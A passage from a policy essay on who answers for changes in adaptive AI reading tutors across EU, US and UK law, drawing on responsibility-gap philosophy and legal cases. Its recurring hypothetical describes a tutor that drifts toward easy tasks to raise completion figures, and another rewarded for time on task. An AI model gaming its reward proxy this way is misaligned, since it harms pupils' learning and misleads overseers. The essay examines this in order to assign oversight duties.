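A vendor might still argue that updating one pupil's record is not "learning" and so falls outside the rule, because the tutor's own rules stay the same. The rule also concerns biased outputs, but a tutor can drift without producing any. In the earlier example, the completion records were accurate, but the tutor still moved towards tasks that taught less. A regulator could call that a failure of risk management or accuracy, but the wording on feedback loops does not clearly cover it.

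Once a system is sold, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life and to check that it still complies. *Recital 155*, part of the Act's official explanation, gives the risks from systems that keep learning as one reason for this monitoring. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

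Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. A year of slow progress in reading would not qualify by itself, but discrimination against pupils who write in dialect might qualify if somebody could establish it.

The model developer also has duties. The vendor and the supplier of any model in a high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added AI models to this rule by name and made breaches punishable by fines. The rule does not expressly require notice before the developer retires a model, so the vendor has to negotiate for it.

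### What the school must do, and when it becomes the provider

Article 14 requires the vendor to design the tutor so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the school authority, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The school authority must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the tutor and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the tutor presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority.

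Public schools, and private bodies that provide public services, must also assess the tutor's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must update the assessment if they consider that one of its elements has changed, such as how they use the tutor or which groups it is likely to affect. The duty to update depends on what the school knows, so a school that never hears of a new grading model has no reason to revise its assessment.

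A school can also take on the vendor's duties without meaning to. Article 25 treats a deployer as the provider in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

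The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose a school subscribes to a general chatbot for planning lessons, and a teacher writes a standing instruction that makes it mark essays and sort pupils into reading groups. If the school adopts this as its marking system, it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The school would then need the same technical documentation, conformity assessment and monitoring plan as a vendor. A European district that designed a chatbot with a vendor, as Dayton did with Jordan, would have to settle early whose name the product carries and who decided its purpose.

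In these cases the original vendor stops being the provider of that particular system, though it must still cooperate. The Omnibus specifies that this includes providing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A vendor can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Schools should check for such a statement before they use a general product for a new purpose.

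### Which EU dates apply to education

The European Union published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those in education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The other new date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, and will not normally affect an AI tutor. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, explains that the technical standards for compliance would not have been ready by the original date.

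The postponement covers the classification rules, the requirements for systems and the main duties of providers and deployers. The articles on monitoring and incident reporting are elsewhere in the Act and still take effect in August 2026. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a tutor as high-risk do not apply yet. On the most natural reading, these articles do not bind any tutor before December 2027.

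If a vendor sold the first copy of a tutor before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to that type of tutor only once its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include those for most state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private school could use an unchanged older tutor indefinitely without the tutor having to meet these rules.

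This gives vendors a reason to bring products to market before the deadline and to describe later updates as minor. The Act does not define a "significant" change in design, and it uses a different term, "substantial modification", for systems that have already passed an assessment. A tutor that replaces its model every few months will probably lose the exemption sooner than one that keeps the same model, but a vendor and a regulator could easily disagree about which update ended it.

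Some parts of the Act already bind schools. Since February 2025, it has banned AI in education that infers emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so a vendor cannot add a camera feature that detects boredom. The Act also bans systems that exploit children's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. An AI tutor that wastes some of a pupil's time would rarely meet that test.

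Vendors and schools must also take measures to support AI literacy among staff, although the Omnibus removed any need to guarantee a particular level. The Act's transparency duties have also applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes. A vendor must make sure pupils know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

The Omnibus also allows vendors and schools, exceptionally, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias. The text gives particular weight to cases where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A school that suspects its AI tutor of marking one ethnic group harshly may therefore have a legal way to check. The provision requires strict safeguards, including deleting the data afterwards, and states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

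National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of these rules, but the EU's AI Office has exclusive authority where the same company or group makes both the model and the product built on it. The AI Office would supervise OpenAI as the provider of study mode, for example, while a national authority would supervise the reading tutor's vendor and the schools. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, with lower limits for small firms. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine a public body, so a state school may face no fine.

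### The United States

In the United States, the main federal law on school records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA). It normally requires a parent's consent before a school discloses a pupil's records. A district can give records to a vendor without consent by treating it as a "school official", but the vendor must do work that the district's staff would otherwise do, stay under the district's direct control in how it uses the records, and use them only for the agreed purpose.

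A vendor that begins selling the records has broken these conditions, but one that uses the same records to choose easier passages probably has not, because it is still providing reading instruction. The Department of Education enforces FERPA and can ultimately withdraw federal money. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that families cannot sue under it.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers online services that collect personal data from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce it. The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had to comply with nearly all of it by 22 April 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). According to The Toy Association's *Updated COPPA Rule Requirements Take Effect April 22* (2026), the rule still requires new parental consent for "material" changes to how a company collects, uses or discloses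 a child's data. A new weight in the tutor's reward may not trigger this duty, although a new data field or a new recipient can.

The amended rule left an old uncertainty about schools in place. For years the FTC has said in guidance that a school may authorise data collection on parents' behalf if the vendor uses the data only for education. The FTC proposed to write this into the rule but did not do so. Loeb & Loeb (2025) report that it wanted to avoid a conflict with changes to FERPA that it expected from the Department of Education. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the proposal would also have required contracts giving schools control over personal data. The FTC also dropped a proposed restriction on using certain data to prompt children to stay online, which was the part of the proposal that came closest to regulating what a product tries to achieve.

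FTC cases follow the same pattern. In 2023 the FTC acted against Edmodo, an online classroom platform, for collecting children's data without valid consent, using it for advertising and leaving schools to handle compliance. The order imposed a $6 million penalty, suspended because Edmodo could not pay, and required the company to delete any models built with unlawfully collected data. The case concerned how Edmodo had obtained and used the data, not whether its product taught children well.

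The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices in general, and this broader power could apply to a tutor's objective. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when, according to the FTC, tests on general content found it was 53% accurate. A vendor could face a similar complaint if it advertises gains in comprehension after it has stopped building the tutor to produce them. The complaint would be based on the advertisement, so a vendor that promises nothing measurable runs less risk.

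Civil-rights law concerns results for pupils, so it is closer to the harm in the invented district. Schools that receive federal money may not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex or disability. The district has this duty even when a vendor's update caused the problem. The Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints.

A grader that marks dialect harshly would usually be a case of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice unintentionally harms one group more than another. Such cases are hard to pursue. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can sue under the main race-discrimination provision only for intentional discrimination, and an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority.

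State law already assigns some duties. California's student privacy statute, in force since 2016, bars vendors from selling pupils' data or using it for targeted advertising. It expressly allows them to use the data for adaptive learning and sets no test for the adaptation's purpose. Since 2024, Tennessee has required school boards to adopt policies on AI. Ohio, where Dayton designed its chatbot, required the same of its districts by July 2026. The Tennessee and Ohio laws do not require a district to approve a product again when it changes.

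Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. A tutor that only sets and marks reading exercises is unlikely to count as a companion chatbot. Colorado passed a broader act in 2024 on AI used in important decisions, including those about access to education. Its legislature has since postponed the act, so a district there should confirm the current text and effective date before relying on it.

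### The United Kingdom

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards for England. They come closer than any American law to addressing AI tutors that change. A supplier that adds features or modifies a product should review its intended purpose and indicate any changes in how schools can use it. The supplier should also test new versions and models for safety before release, and the product should "consistently perform as intended".

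The standards also cover product design. Suppliers should avoid flattery and not design interactions "to prolong use, for increased engagement or revenue". Learner-facing products should have default time limits, give hints before full solutions and report to teachers how long each pupil uses them. Suppliers should publish a plan for the product's effect on child development, with outcome measures and review dates. If a vendor followed this last standard, a school would have a published measure of success to compare with the proxy.

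The standards are guidance, not law. govdiff (2026), a site that tracks edits to government pages, shows that the department changed the document's title from "expectations" to "standards" in January 2026, but most of its demands still begin with "we expect". The document gives the department no power to fine a vendor or withdraw a product.

The standards have some indirect force. Schools in England must have regard to the government's statutory safeguarding guidance, which has referred schools to the standards since 2025. A school can also write the standards into a contract. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, called the January changes significant and suspected that many tools already in schools would not yet meet them.

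*Primary Education* (Bailey, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, shows how important the standards are. A member had asked what the department was doing to ensure that schools and parents knew about and consented to AI features in platforms such as Google's before primary pupils could use them. The minister replied that any use of AI by pupils needed careful assessment and referred to the standards.

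Under the UK GDPR, the school is usually the controller because it decides why and how the tutor uses pupils' data, while the vendor processes the data on its behalf. A vendor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. If the processing is likely to be high-risk, the controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment and review it when the risk changes. The Department for Education also expects vendors to conduct these assessments throughout a product's life and to have a lawful basis before they use pupils' data to train models. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law and can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

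Privacy law generally does not regulate what a system pursues, but the ICO's Children's Code partly does. It tells online services not to use children's data in ways that harm their wellbeing, and warns against using the data to keep children engaged for longer. A court or the ICO must take the code into account where it is relevant. The code covers some educational products, especially where the vendor decides how to use the data. A vendor that acts only on a school's instructions may fall outside it.

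State schools must also have due regard to equality in their work. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that a Welsh police force had breached this duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to reveal its training data, but that did not excuse the force. A head teacher who relies wholly on a vendor's assurance about dialect would be in a weak position.

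### One change under three sets of rules

Suppose the reading tutor is first rewarded for correct answers to comprehension questions, a better proxy than completed exercises. In November 2026 the vendor changes the target to time on task. A nine-minute exercise now earns the tutor three times as much reward as a three-minute one, whereas before, a correct answer earned the same reward however long the pupil took. The tutor collects no new data, because it already recorded the minutes, and the vendor still promises better reading in its brochure.

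None of the Act's high-risk duties yet applies to the tutor in a state school in Lyon. The school should review its data protection assessment if the risk to pupils has changed, but it can do so only if it knows the tutor has changed. The change comes too early to end the exemption for older products, so if the tutor's design stays the same from December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it until August 2030.

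The same edit in March 2028 could have different results depending on when the tutor was first sold. If the tutor was already on the market before December 2027, the edit might count as a significant change in design, and all the high-risk duties would then apply at once. A tutor first sold in January 2028 would already have passed its assessment. Its vendor would have to correct the documentation on what the tutor optimises for and decide whether the edit was a substantial modification. Since the stated purpose is still better reading, the answer would depend on whether the new target affected compliance with the other requirements. The vendor makes that judgement first, and an authority may never examine it.

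In an Ohio district, the change probably does not trigger FERPA, because the vendor uses the same records for the same service. COPPA would matter if the new use of the minutes were a "material" change, but the vendor can argue that it still uses them to personalise reading practice. The FTC could act if the vendor kept claiming gains in comprehension that it could no longer support. The Office for Civil Rights could act if the change harmed a protected group and somebody complained. No federal law requires the vendor to tell the district about the change beforehand.

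England has the clearest rule against this change. In an English academy, the change conflicts with the standard against prolonging use if the vendor made it to increase engagement. The vendor should also have tested the new version and reviewed its stated purpose. Enforcement is weak, however, because the school's practical remedies come from its contract and the ICO's powers depend on showing that personal data was misused.

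The duties under these laws depend largely on what data the system collects. Suppose the vendor kept comprehension as the target but began recording pupils' voices to check their pronunciation. This might well improve teaching, but it would call for a review of the data protection assessment in Lyon and in England, and new consent or school authorisation for children under 13 in Ohio. The change of target could do more harm to pupils' reading, yet it triggers fewer duties because it involves no new data.

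The table sorts the duties that matter most when an AI tutor changes. A duty counts as unassigned if no binding rule gives it to anyone, even if guidance recommends it.

| Status in October 2026 | Where | Duty | Who bears it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | EU and UK | Review the data protection assessment when the risk changes | School, as controller | Data protection authority; in the UK, the ICO |
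| Assigned | EU | Make sure pupils know they are dealing with AI | Vendor | National authority or AI Office |
| Assigned | US | Obtain new consent for material changes in the use of data from children under 13 | Vendor, sometimes through the school | FTC and state attorneys general |
| Assigned | US | Keep advertising claims true after an update | Vendor | FTC |
| Assigned | US | Avoid discrimination in federally funded schools | District | Office for Civil Rights; courts for intentional discrimination |
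| Assigned | UK | Have due regard to equality while using the tutor | State school | Courts and the equality regulator |
| Not yet in force: 2 December 2027 | EU | Record what the tutor optimises for, and reassess it after a substantial modification | Vendor, or a school that has become the provider | National authority or AI Office |
| Not yet in force: 2 December 2027 | EU | Reduce biased feedback loops and monitor the tutor after sale | Vendor, or a school that has become the provider | National authority or AI Office |
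| Not yet in force: 2 December 2027 | EU | Appoint competent overseers, monitor use and suspend it if a risk appears | School | National authority |
| Not yet in force: 2 August 2030 | EU | Bring older, unchanged systems for public authorities into line | Vendor and school | National authority or AI Office |
| Unassigned | US; in England, guidance only | Test each new version before pupils use it | Nobody | Nobody |
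| Unassigned | All three; in England, guidance covers changes of use | Tell the school before changing the proxy | Nobody | Nobody |
| Unassigned | All three | Check that a rise in the proxy still goes with better reading | Nobody | Nobody |
| Unassigned | All three | Keep the old model available for a rollback | Nobody | Nobody |

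## Dividing the remaining duties between vendor, school and regulator

Existing law does not clearly assign several duties, such as testing new versions of a tutor and keeping the old model for a rollback. A district can assign these duties by contract, but it first has to decide who ought to have them. An influential argument in philosophy implies that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does if it keeps learning.

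### Whether anyone can answer for a machine that learns

Matthias writes in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user because it sets out what the machine does in normal use. Someone whose candle burns down the house is therefore responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles do not explode in normal use.

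A machine that learns during use upsets this arrangement. Matthias describes a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own settings since installation. The building's staff gave no command that caused the delay. The delay is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that neither maker nor user had enough control to deserve blame. He also thinks that society cannot do without such machines, so it will have to find a new way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

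The argument depends on the claim that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, which is true of single decisions but much less true of patterns. No engineer could have said which passage a given pupil would get on a given morning, but anyone who compared the tutor's reward with the completion rates for easy and hard tasks could have foreseen that the tutor would come to favour easy ones. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error by one of them. That is a fair answer about one missed meeting, but the harm in the invented district was a pattern across thousands of tasks, which is the kind of harm statistics can predict.

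The claim that society has no alternative is also weaker in a school. Matthias was writing about planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis in places without a specialist. Schools taught reading before adaptive tutors existed, and a vendor could freeze the rule for choosing tasks during term and update it in the holidays. Matthias's argument also does not apply to changes in the inventory that people choose to make, such as switching to a new model.

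According to *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024), the most obvious reply to Matthias is that the people who deployed the machine knew it would be unpredictable and could have chosen not to use it. The usual answer is that refusing all unpredictable machines would mean losing their benefits. With a reading tutor, a district could instead use the product and watch for foreseeable patterns.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument that there is no gap whether or not a harm can be traced to people, because either those people are responsible or the demand for someone to blame was mistaken. According to Vallor and Vierkant, Tigard also notes that people already answer for dogs that bite unpredictably, and that one can demand better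 behaviour in future without first settling who was to blame.

This reasoning is more useful for assigning blame than for deciding who must repair the harm. In the invented district, several people contributed to the harm, each by doing something permissible. Perhaps none of them deserves blame, but somebody still has to mark the answers again and give the pupils harder texts. Tigard's argument does not establish who should do this, although his emphasis on future conduct suggests that a school can decide in advance.

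Vallor and Vierkant agree with Tigard that responsibility involves more than control and knowledge. They cite psychological research suggesting that people often act under influences they do not notice, such as hunger or implicit bias, and later give reasons that are not the real ones. People still hold each other responsible, and Vallor and Vierkant defend this because it teaches people to take more care. But they think it works only between parties who are vulnerable to each other. A driver who has to face the person he injured is likely to drive differently. The people who build and run an AI system rarely face anyone it has harmed, which Vallor and Vierkant call the vulnerability gap. In the invented district, the engineer who shortened the passages never met a pupil who read them. Their argument is philosophical and they do not measure the effect, but it is a reason to give each duty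 to someone families can reach, or who at least has to answer their complaints.

Peter Königs takes a position between these two, accepting that responsibility gaps may occur but thinking they give little cause for concern, because anyone who was negligent, reckless or malicious can still be blamed. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that this is incoherent because a responsibility gap, like a calamity, is bad by definition, so one cannot admit that it exists and remain indifferent. Much of this dispute is about words. Champagne's claim that gaps arise only from autonomy in a strict sense resembling free will matters more for schools. A machine is not autonomous in that sense if its maker had some input into the particular act. The reading tutor's vendor chose the reward that favoured easy passages, so even on Champagne's account the vendor bears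 some responsibility.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) reach a similar conclusion through a different argument in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They argue that a harm caused by an autonomous machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, developers, manufacturers or regulators, and that the real problem is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. For a district, the question then becomes who should have been keeping the risk down since September, rather than who was at fault in June.

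### Four kinds of gap

The writers disagree partly because they mean different things by responsibility. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of gap, all of which could occur with the reading tutor.

A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm, the case that concerned Matthias. A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their actions to one another, as when a teacher cannot tell a mother why her daughter keeps getting easy texts. A public accountability gap exists when a public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens, as when a district's board cannot say what its tutor is built to maximise. An active responsibility gap exists when people in a position to prevent a harm do not see that as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it. For example, an engineer might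 think of completed exercises as a purely technical target.

Culpability is probably the least urgent of these for a school. Pupils who have spent a year on texts that were too easy need an explanation and better teaching more than they need someone to be punished. A district can arrange for both without settling who is to blame if it decides beforehand who must explain what went wrong and correct it.

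Some philosophers accept that a few harms will have nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges. A bridge occasionally collapses even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society tolerates this if the risk was as low as technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we already know which precautions are reasonable for AI, which is the hard question. Bridge engineers share standards for safe loads, but vendors and schools have no agreed figure for how far an AI tutor's mix of easy and hard tasks may shift before a careful vendor would step in.

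*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes another division, between gaps in knowledge and misalignments of control. The distinction is useful because the person who can see a problem with a tutor often can't stop it.

### Many hands and misplaced blame

When many people each contribute a little to a harm, as can happen in large organisations, it may be impossible to find one who did enough to answer for it. Political theorists have called this the problem of many hands since 1980. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI makes the problem worse but did not create it. In their example, a crash of a partly automated car might involve the driver, the carmaker, two software companies, the other drivers whose data trained the system, a standards agency and the office that issued the licence.

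The invented district had fewer hands, but enough. Each party to the troubled year could truthfully say that it had acted reasonably.

Outsourcing adds to the difficulty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on research into public agencies, where officials who once dealt with citizens face to face have lost much of their discretion to programmers and data analysts. These specialists often work for private contractors who are unwilling or unable to explain a mistake. Something similar happens when a school adopts an adaptive tutor. A teacher who chose a pupil's next text could explain the choice to a parent, but after the purchase, an engineer whom the parents do not know writes the rule that chooses it.

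The blame may then fall on whoever is closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents involving automated systems, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. She found that public accounts focused on the operators, even though the systems' design had left them with limited control or misleading information. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision, and so protects the technology and its makers.

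In a school, the teacher is the nearest operator. Elish's evidence comes from case histories in other industries, so it does not show how often teachers are blamed for a system's failures, but the conditions are similar. A teacher can see each pupil's reading level and swap one passage for another, so she appears to supervise the tutor. If 30 pupils each read ten passages a day, spending 20 seconds checking each choice would take her 100 minutes, and she still would not see the rule behind the choices. Matthias noticed the same difficulty in medical diagnosis, where nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to check every result.

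Human approval can work where the volume is low and the person sees the whole output. Dickey (2026), in *Instructional Governance by Design*, describes a university tool that drafts replies to students' questions on a course forum. Staff read, edit and approve each reply before it appears, and the number of edits gives some indication of whether they are really reviewing the drafts. It is fair to hold staff responsible for replies they approve this way. The reading tutor has no such step, so a policy that only requires a "human in the loop" would expose its teachers to blame for output they do not control.

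### The vendor

Based on the inventory, the vendor is the natural holder of most duties, because it can see nearly every change to the reading tutor, can reverse most of them, and chose what the tutor maximises. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. The robot's maker decided what it should optimise and could have limited its speed, which counts against Matthias's suggestion that perhaps nobody is responsible. A tutor's vendor is in the same position when it rewards completions and sets no minimum share of hard tasks.

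The vendor also gains from the harm, which is a serious reason not to leave everything to it. Rising completion figures help it sell renewals, so it has little incentive to look for evidence that pupils are reading no better. If it did look, it would be judging its own product.

Vendors may also fail to examine what they can see. The EDDS Institute, which audits educational technology, assessed ten widely used platforms between September and December 2025, testing the claims in the companies' documents against how the products behaved. Its written evidence to the UK Parliament's Education Committee reports that the companies typically offered policies to show compliance, with little proof of working controls. In several cases they could not produce a completed data protection impact assessment or evidence of security testing, or show who was responsible for governing data. Oversight of AI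 features was often weak or absent.

The EDDS Institute's evidence is limited because it names no vendors, gives no count for most of the failings and had not yet published its full audit report. The institute also recommends independent audits, which it conducts itself. Even so, its auditors looked inside the products, which very few schools can do. They found that some platforms with a convincing account of their compliance lacked practical safeguards, while some that were technically sound had poor governance. A school that reads only the documents could therefore reject the better product.

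A vendor can also go out of business. Sequeira reports that the Los Angeles school district paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, which later filed for bankruptcy and whose founder faced fraud charges. A company with no engineers left is unlikely to keep a promise to restore an earlier version. The vendor should therefore hold the duties that require access to the system, such as testing it, announcing changes and keeping old copies. It should not decide alone whether pupils are learning, and the district needs its own copy of any records it could not replace.

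### The school authority and its capacity

The school authority chose the tutor and requires pupils to use it, so families have good reason to expect an answer from the authority. Unlike the vendor, it can measure reading with tests that the vendor did not design, and it can stop pupils using the product whether or not the vendor agrees. Chicago's public schools, for example, began blocking unapproved AI products on their network in December 2025, according to Sequeira.

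The EDDS Institute, however, argues forcefully that it is unfair to give schools duties they cannot perform. UK guidance expects schools to check legal compliance, data protection, security and safeguarding, but the institute found that vendors often could not supply the information schools needed for these checks. It describes schools as responsible for systems "they cannot meaningfully evaluate or control". Every school also has to assess the same product separately, which wastes effort and leads to inconsistent decisions.

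American reporting from August 2026 suggests the same. Sequeira cites a report by Instructure, which found that districts had access to an average of 3,001 digital tools. Spending one hour a year on each would take more than one and a half full-time employees. But students and educators used only four of the tools on average, so a district could check a handful of heavily used products properly and block many of the others. Instructure sells a learning platform, and its figures count all digital tools, not only those with AI.

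Even a well-prepared district may examine the wrong things. The Allentown district in Pennsylvania reviews AI products in two phases, and its superintendent told Sequeira that it has strong internal capacity. Vendors must agree that the district owns chat logs and that they will not sell pupils' data or train models on it. These conditions are sensible, but they would not have prevented the reading tutor from drifting towards easy passages, because the tutor needed no new data to do so.

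Surveys show that many districts have less capacity than Allentown. The research organisation RAND found that 48% of US districts had trained teachers in AI by autumn 2024, about twice the share of a year earlier. The figure was 67% in low-poverty districts and 39% in high-poverty ones. In a 2025 RAND survey, 45% of principals said that their school or district had a policy or guidance on AI. These shares have probably risen since, partly because states such as Ohio now require policies. They still overstate the capacity for oversight, because a teacher can learn to use an AI tool well without learning to notice that it has changed.

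Schools can notice effects more easily than causes. An education specialist at Arizona State University told Sequeira that a middle-school teacher piloting an AI tool saw that it misread or unfairly penalised pupils who were learning English. The pupils had noticed it too. This is a second-hand anecdote about one classroom, but it shows that people without access to the code can discover a problem with marking. They need somebody to report it to and a vendor who has to respond.

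Districts can also share the work. In California, vendors sign a common privacy agreement and districts can search a database of signatories, so each district doesn't have to negotiate its own terms. The agreement covers data, but districts could use the same arrangement for vendors' promises about updates. A small district would still have to watch its own pupils' progress, but it would not need a lawyer and an engineer for every product.

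### The regulator

Neither the vendor nor the district can force the other to act beyond what their contract provides. This matters because, Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?*, there is no accountability without a sanction. Kun defines someone as accountable to a forum if the forum can ask them for information, discuss it with them and impose a sanction. His model is the Magna Carta of 1215, which provided for a council of 25 barons who could challenge the king and use force against him if he offered no redress. The sanction is meant to improve future conduct, so the process should end with a change to the AI system.

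A dissatisfied district can usually ask questions and discuss the answers, but its main sanction is to cancel or not renew the contract. That may be enough against a small vendor, but one with thousands of customers loses little when a single district leaves. Kun notes that market pressure does discipline makers of wireless equipment, because customers will not buy a hotspot that fails to connect to some of their devices. Customers notice that failure at once. When a reading tutor drifts towards easy tasks, however, pupils finish more exercises and the product appears to be doing well, so market pressure encourages the drift.

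A regulator can demand records that a vendor has refused to give a district, and it can combine complaints from many districts. A marking fault that affects six pupils in each of 50 districts might look like chance to each district, but a regulator that received all 50 reports would see 300 pupils with the same problem.

Regulators are distant from classrooms and usually learn about a problem last. The reading tutor relearns its task rule every night, and no public authority could examine hundreds of versions of one product a year. In the invented district, the regulator did nothing because nobody complained. Many places also lack a regulator with suitable powers. Sequeira reports that the US Department of Education has given districts little guidance even on buying AI. If a district assigned daily oversight to such a body, nobody would carry it out.

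The regulator's role should therefore be narrow. The regulator should set minimum requirements that no contract can remove, and compel vendors to disclose or correct something when they refuse. It could also require independent audits and approval before sale, but the daily work has to stay with people who can see the system or its pupils.

### Two cases of who had to answer

Two disputes show where responsibility has fallen in practice. Neither system is known to have changed its own goals, but both cases are relevant because an institution had bought software it could not fully inspect, and the people affected demanded an explanation.

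During the pandemic, the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam used Proctorio, a program that watches students through their webcams during exams. Robin Pocornie, a Black student, said that the program repeatedly failed to detect her face and that she had to shine a lamp on herself to take her exams. In 2022 she filed a complaint with the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights against the university, not the software company.

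In an interim opinion in December 2022, the institute found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, partly because research had shown that face detection often works less well on darker skin. The university then had to disprove that presumption. It produced an analysis of exam data, and in October 2023 the institute concluded that the software had not disadvantaged Pocornie because of her race. The institute also found that the university had not handled her complaint carefully enough. The institute's opinions are not binding.

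The outcome shows how the burden of proof shifted to the university, though not that the software discriminated. Pocornie could not examine the program and did not have to prove how it worked. Once she had described a plausible disadvantage, the university that had chosen the software had to account for it, and could do so only because data from the exams was available. A school that keeps no logs of its tutor's marking would have much less to offer in reply. The complaint procedure, which was also criticized, was entirely within the university's control.

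The Houston Independent School District used a statistical system from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept its method secret. The teachers' union sued the district, and in 2017 a federal court let the union go to trial on its claim that the district had denied teachers due process because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. The court rejected the union's other constitutional claims. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could independently verify.

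The district again had to answer for the formula, although it had neither written it nor seen it in full. The court reasoned that if a public body's secret algorithm prevents a fair process, the body should give up the policy. It did not require SAS to reveal its secrets. The case settled, so no trial decided whether Houston had broken the law. Pupils who receive easy passages also do not have the same constitutional protection as employees who may lose their jobs.

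Errors were also hard to correct in Houston. The district had told teachers that correcting one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. A tutor that learns from all its pupils could be similarly hard to correct if faulty marks had shaped its rule for choosing tasks. Somebody should decide who will pay for such a correction before anyone needs it.

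Families and staff tend to seek redress from the institution they know. In federal lawsuits that Sequeira describes in Arizona and Kansas, for example, students and parents are challenging school districts' use of Gaggle, a program that monitors pupils' accounts. A district therefore cannot escape responsibility by assigning every duty to its vendor, but it can require the vendor to supply the records and corrections the district will need.

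### A rule for assigning each duty

To assign most of the duties, it is enough to ask who can see the problem, who can stop it, who gains if it continues, and who can repair the damage.

The duty to watch for a problem should go to someone who can see the relevant facts, the duty to prevent it to someone who can stop it, and the duty to repair the damage to someone who can repair it. A party that profits from a change should not be the only judge of whether it did harm, although it can reasonably be asked to pay for the repair. When two parties qualify for a duty, the district should choose one and require the other to provide whatever the chosen party needs, because shared duties bring back the problem of many hands.

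Each duty should be assigned to a particular post, such as the vendor's head of engineering, because responsibility can also be spread among many people within an organisation. Within the district, an official who recommended the tutor also benefits if it appears successful, so someone else should compare the completion figures with the reading scores.

| Duty for the reading tutor | Who can see | Who can stop or repair | Who gains from neglect | Single holder |
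|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test each new version before pupils use it, and send the district the results | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor's head of engineering |
| Tell the district before changing the reward, model or instructions | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor's product manager |
| Obtain early notice when the model developer plans to retire a model | Model developer | Vendor, through its own contract | Model developer | Vendor's product manager |
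| Keep the last approved version ready to restore | Vendor | Vendor, while the old model remains available | Vendor and model developer | Vendor's head of engineering |
| Compare completions with independent reading scores | District, with the vendor's figures | District | Vendor, and the official who chose the tutor | District's director of assessment |
| Suspend the tutor if pupils are losing out | District | District | Vendor | District superintendent |
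| Collect complaints about marking and send them to the vendor | Teachers, pupils and parents | School | Vendor | School principal |
| Mark stored answers again after a grading fault | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor's head of engineering |
| Teach pupils what they missed | School | School | District, which saves money | School principal |
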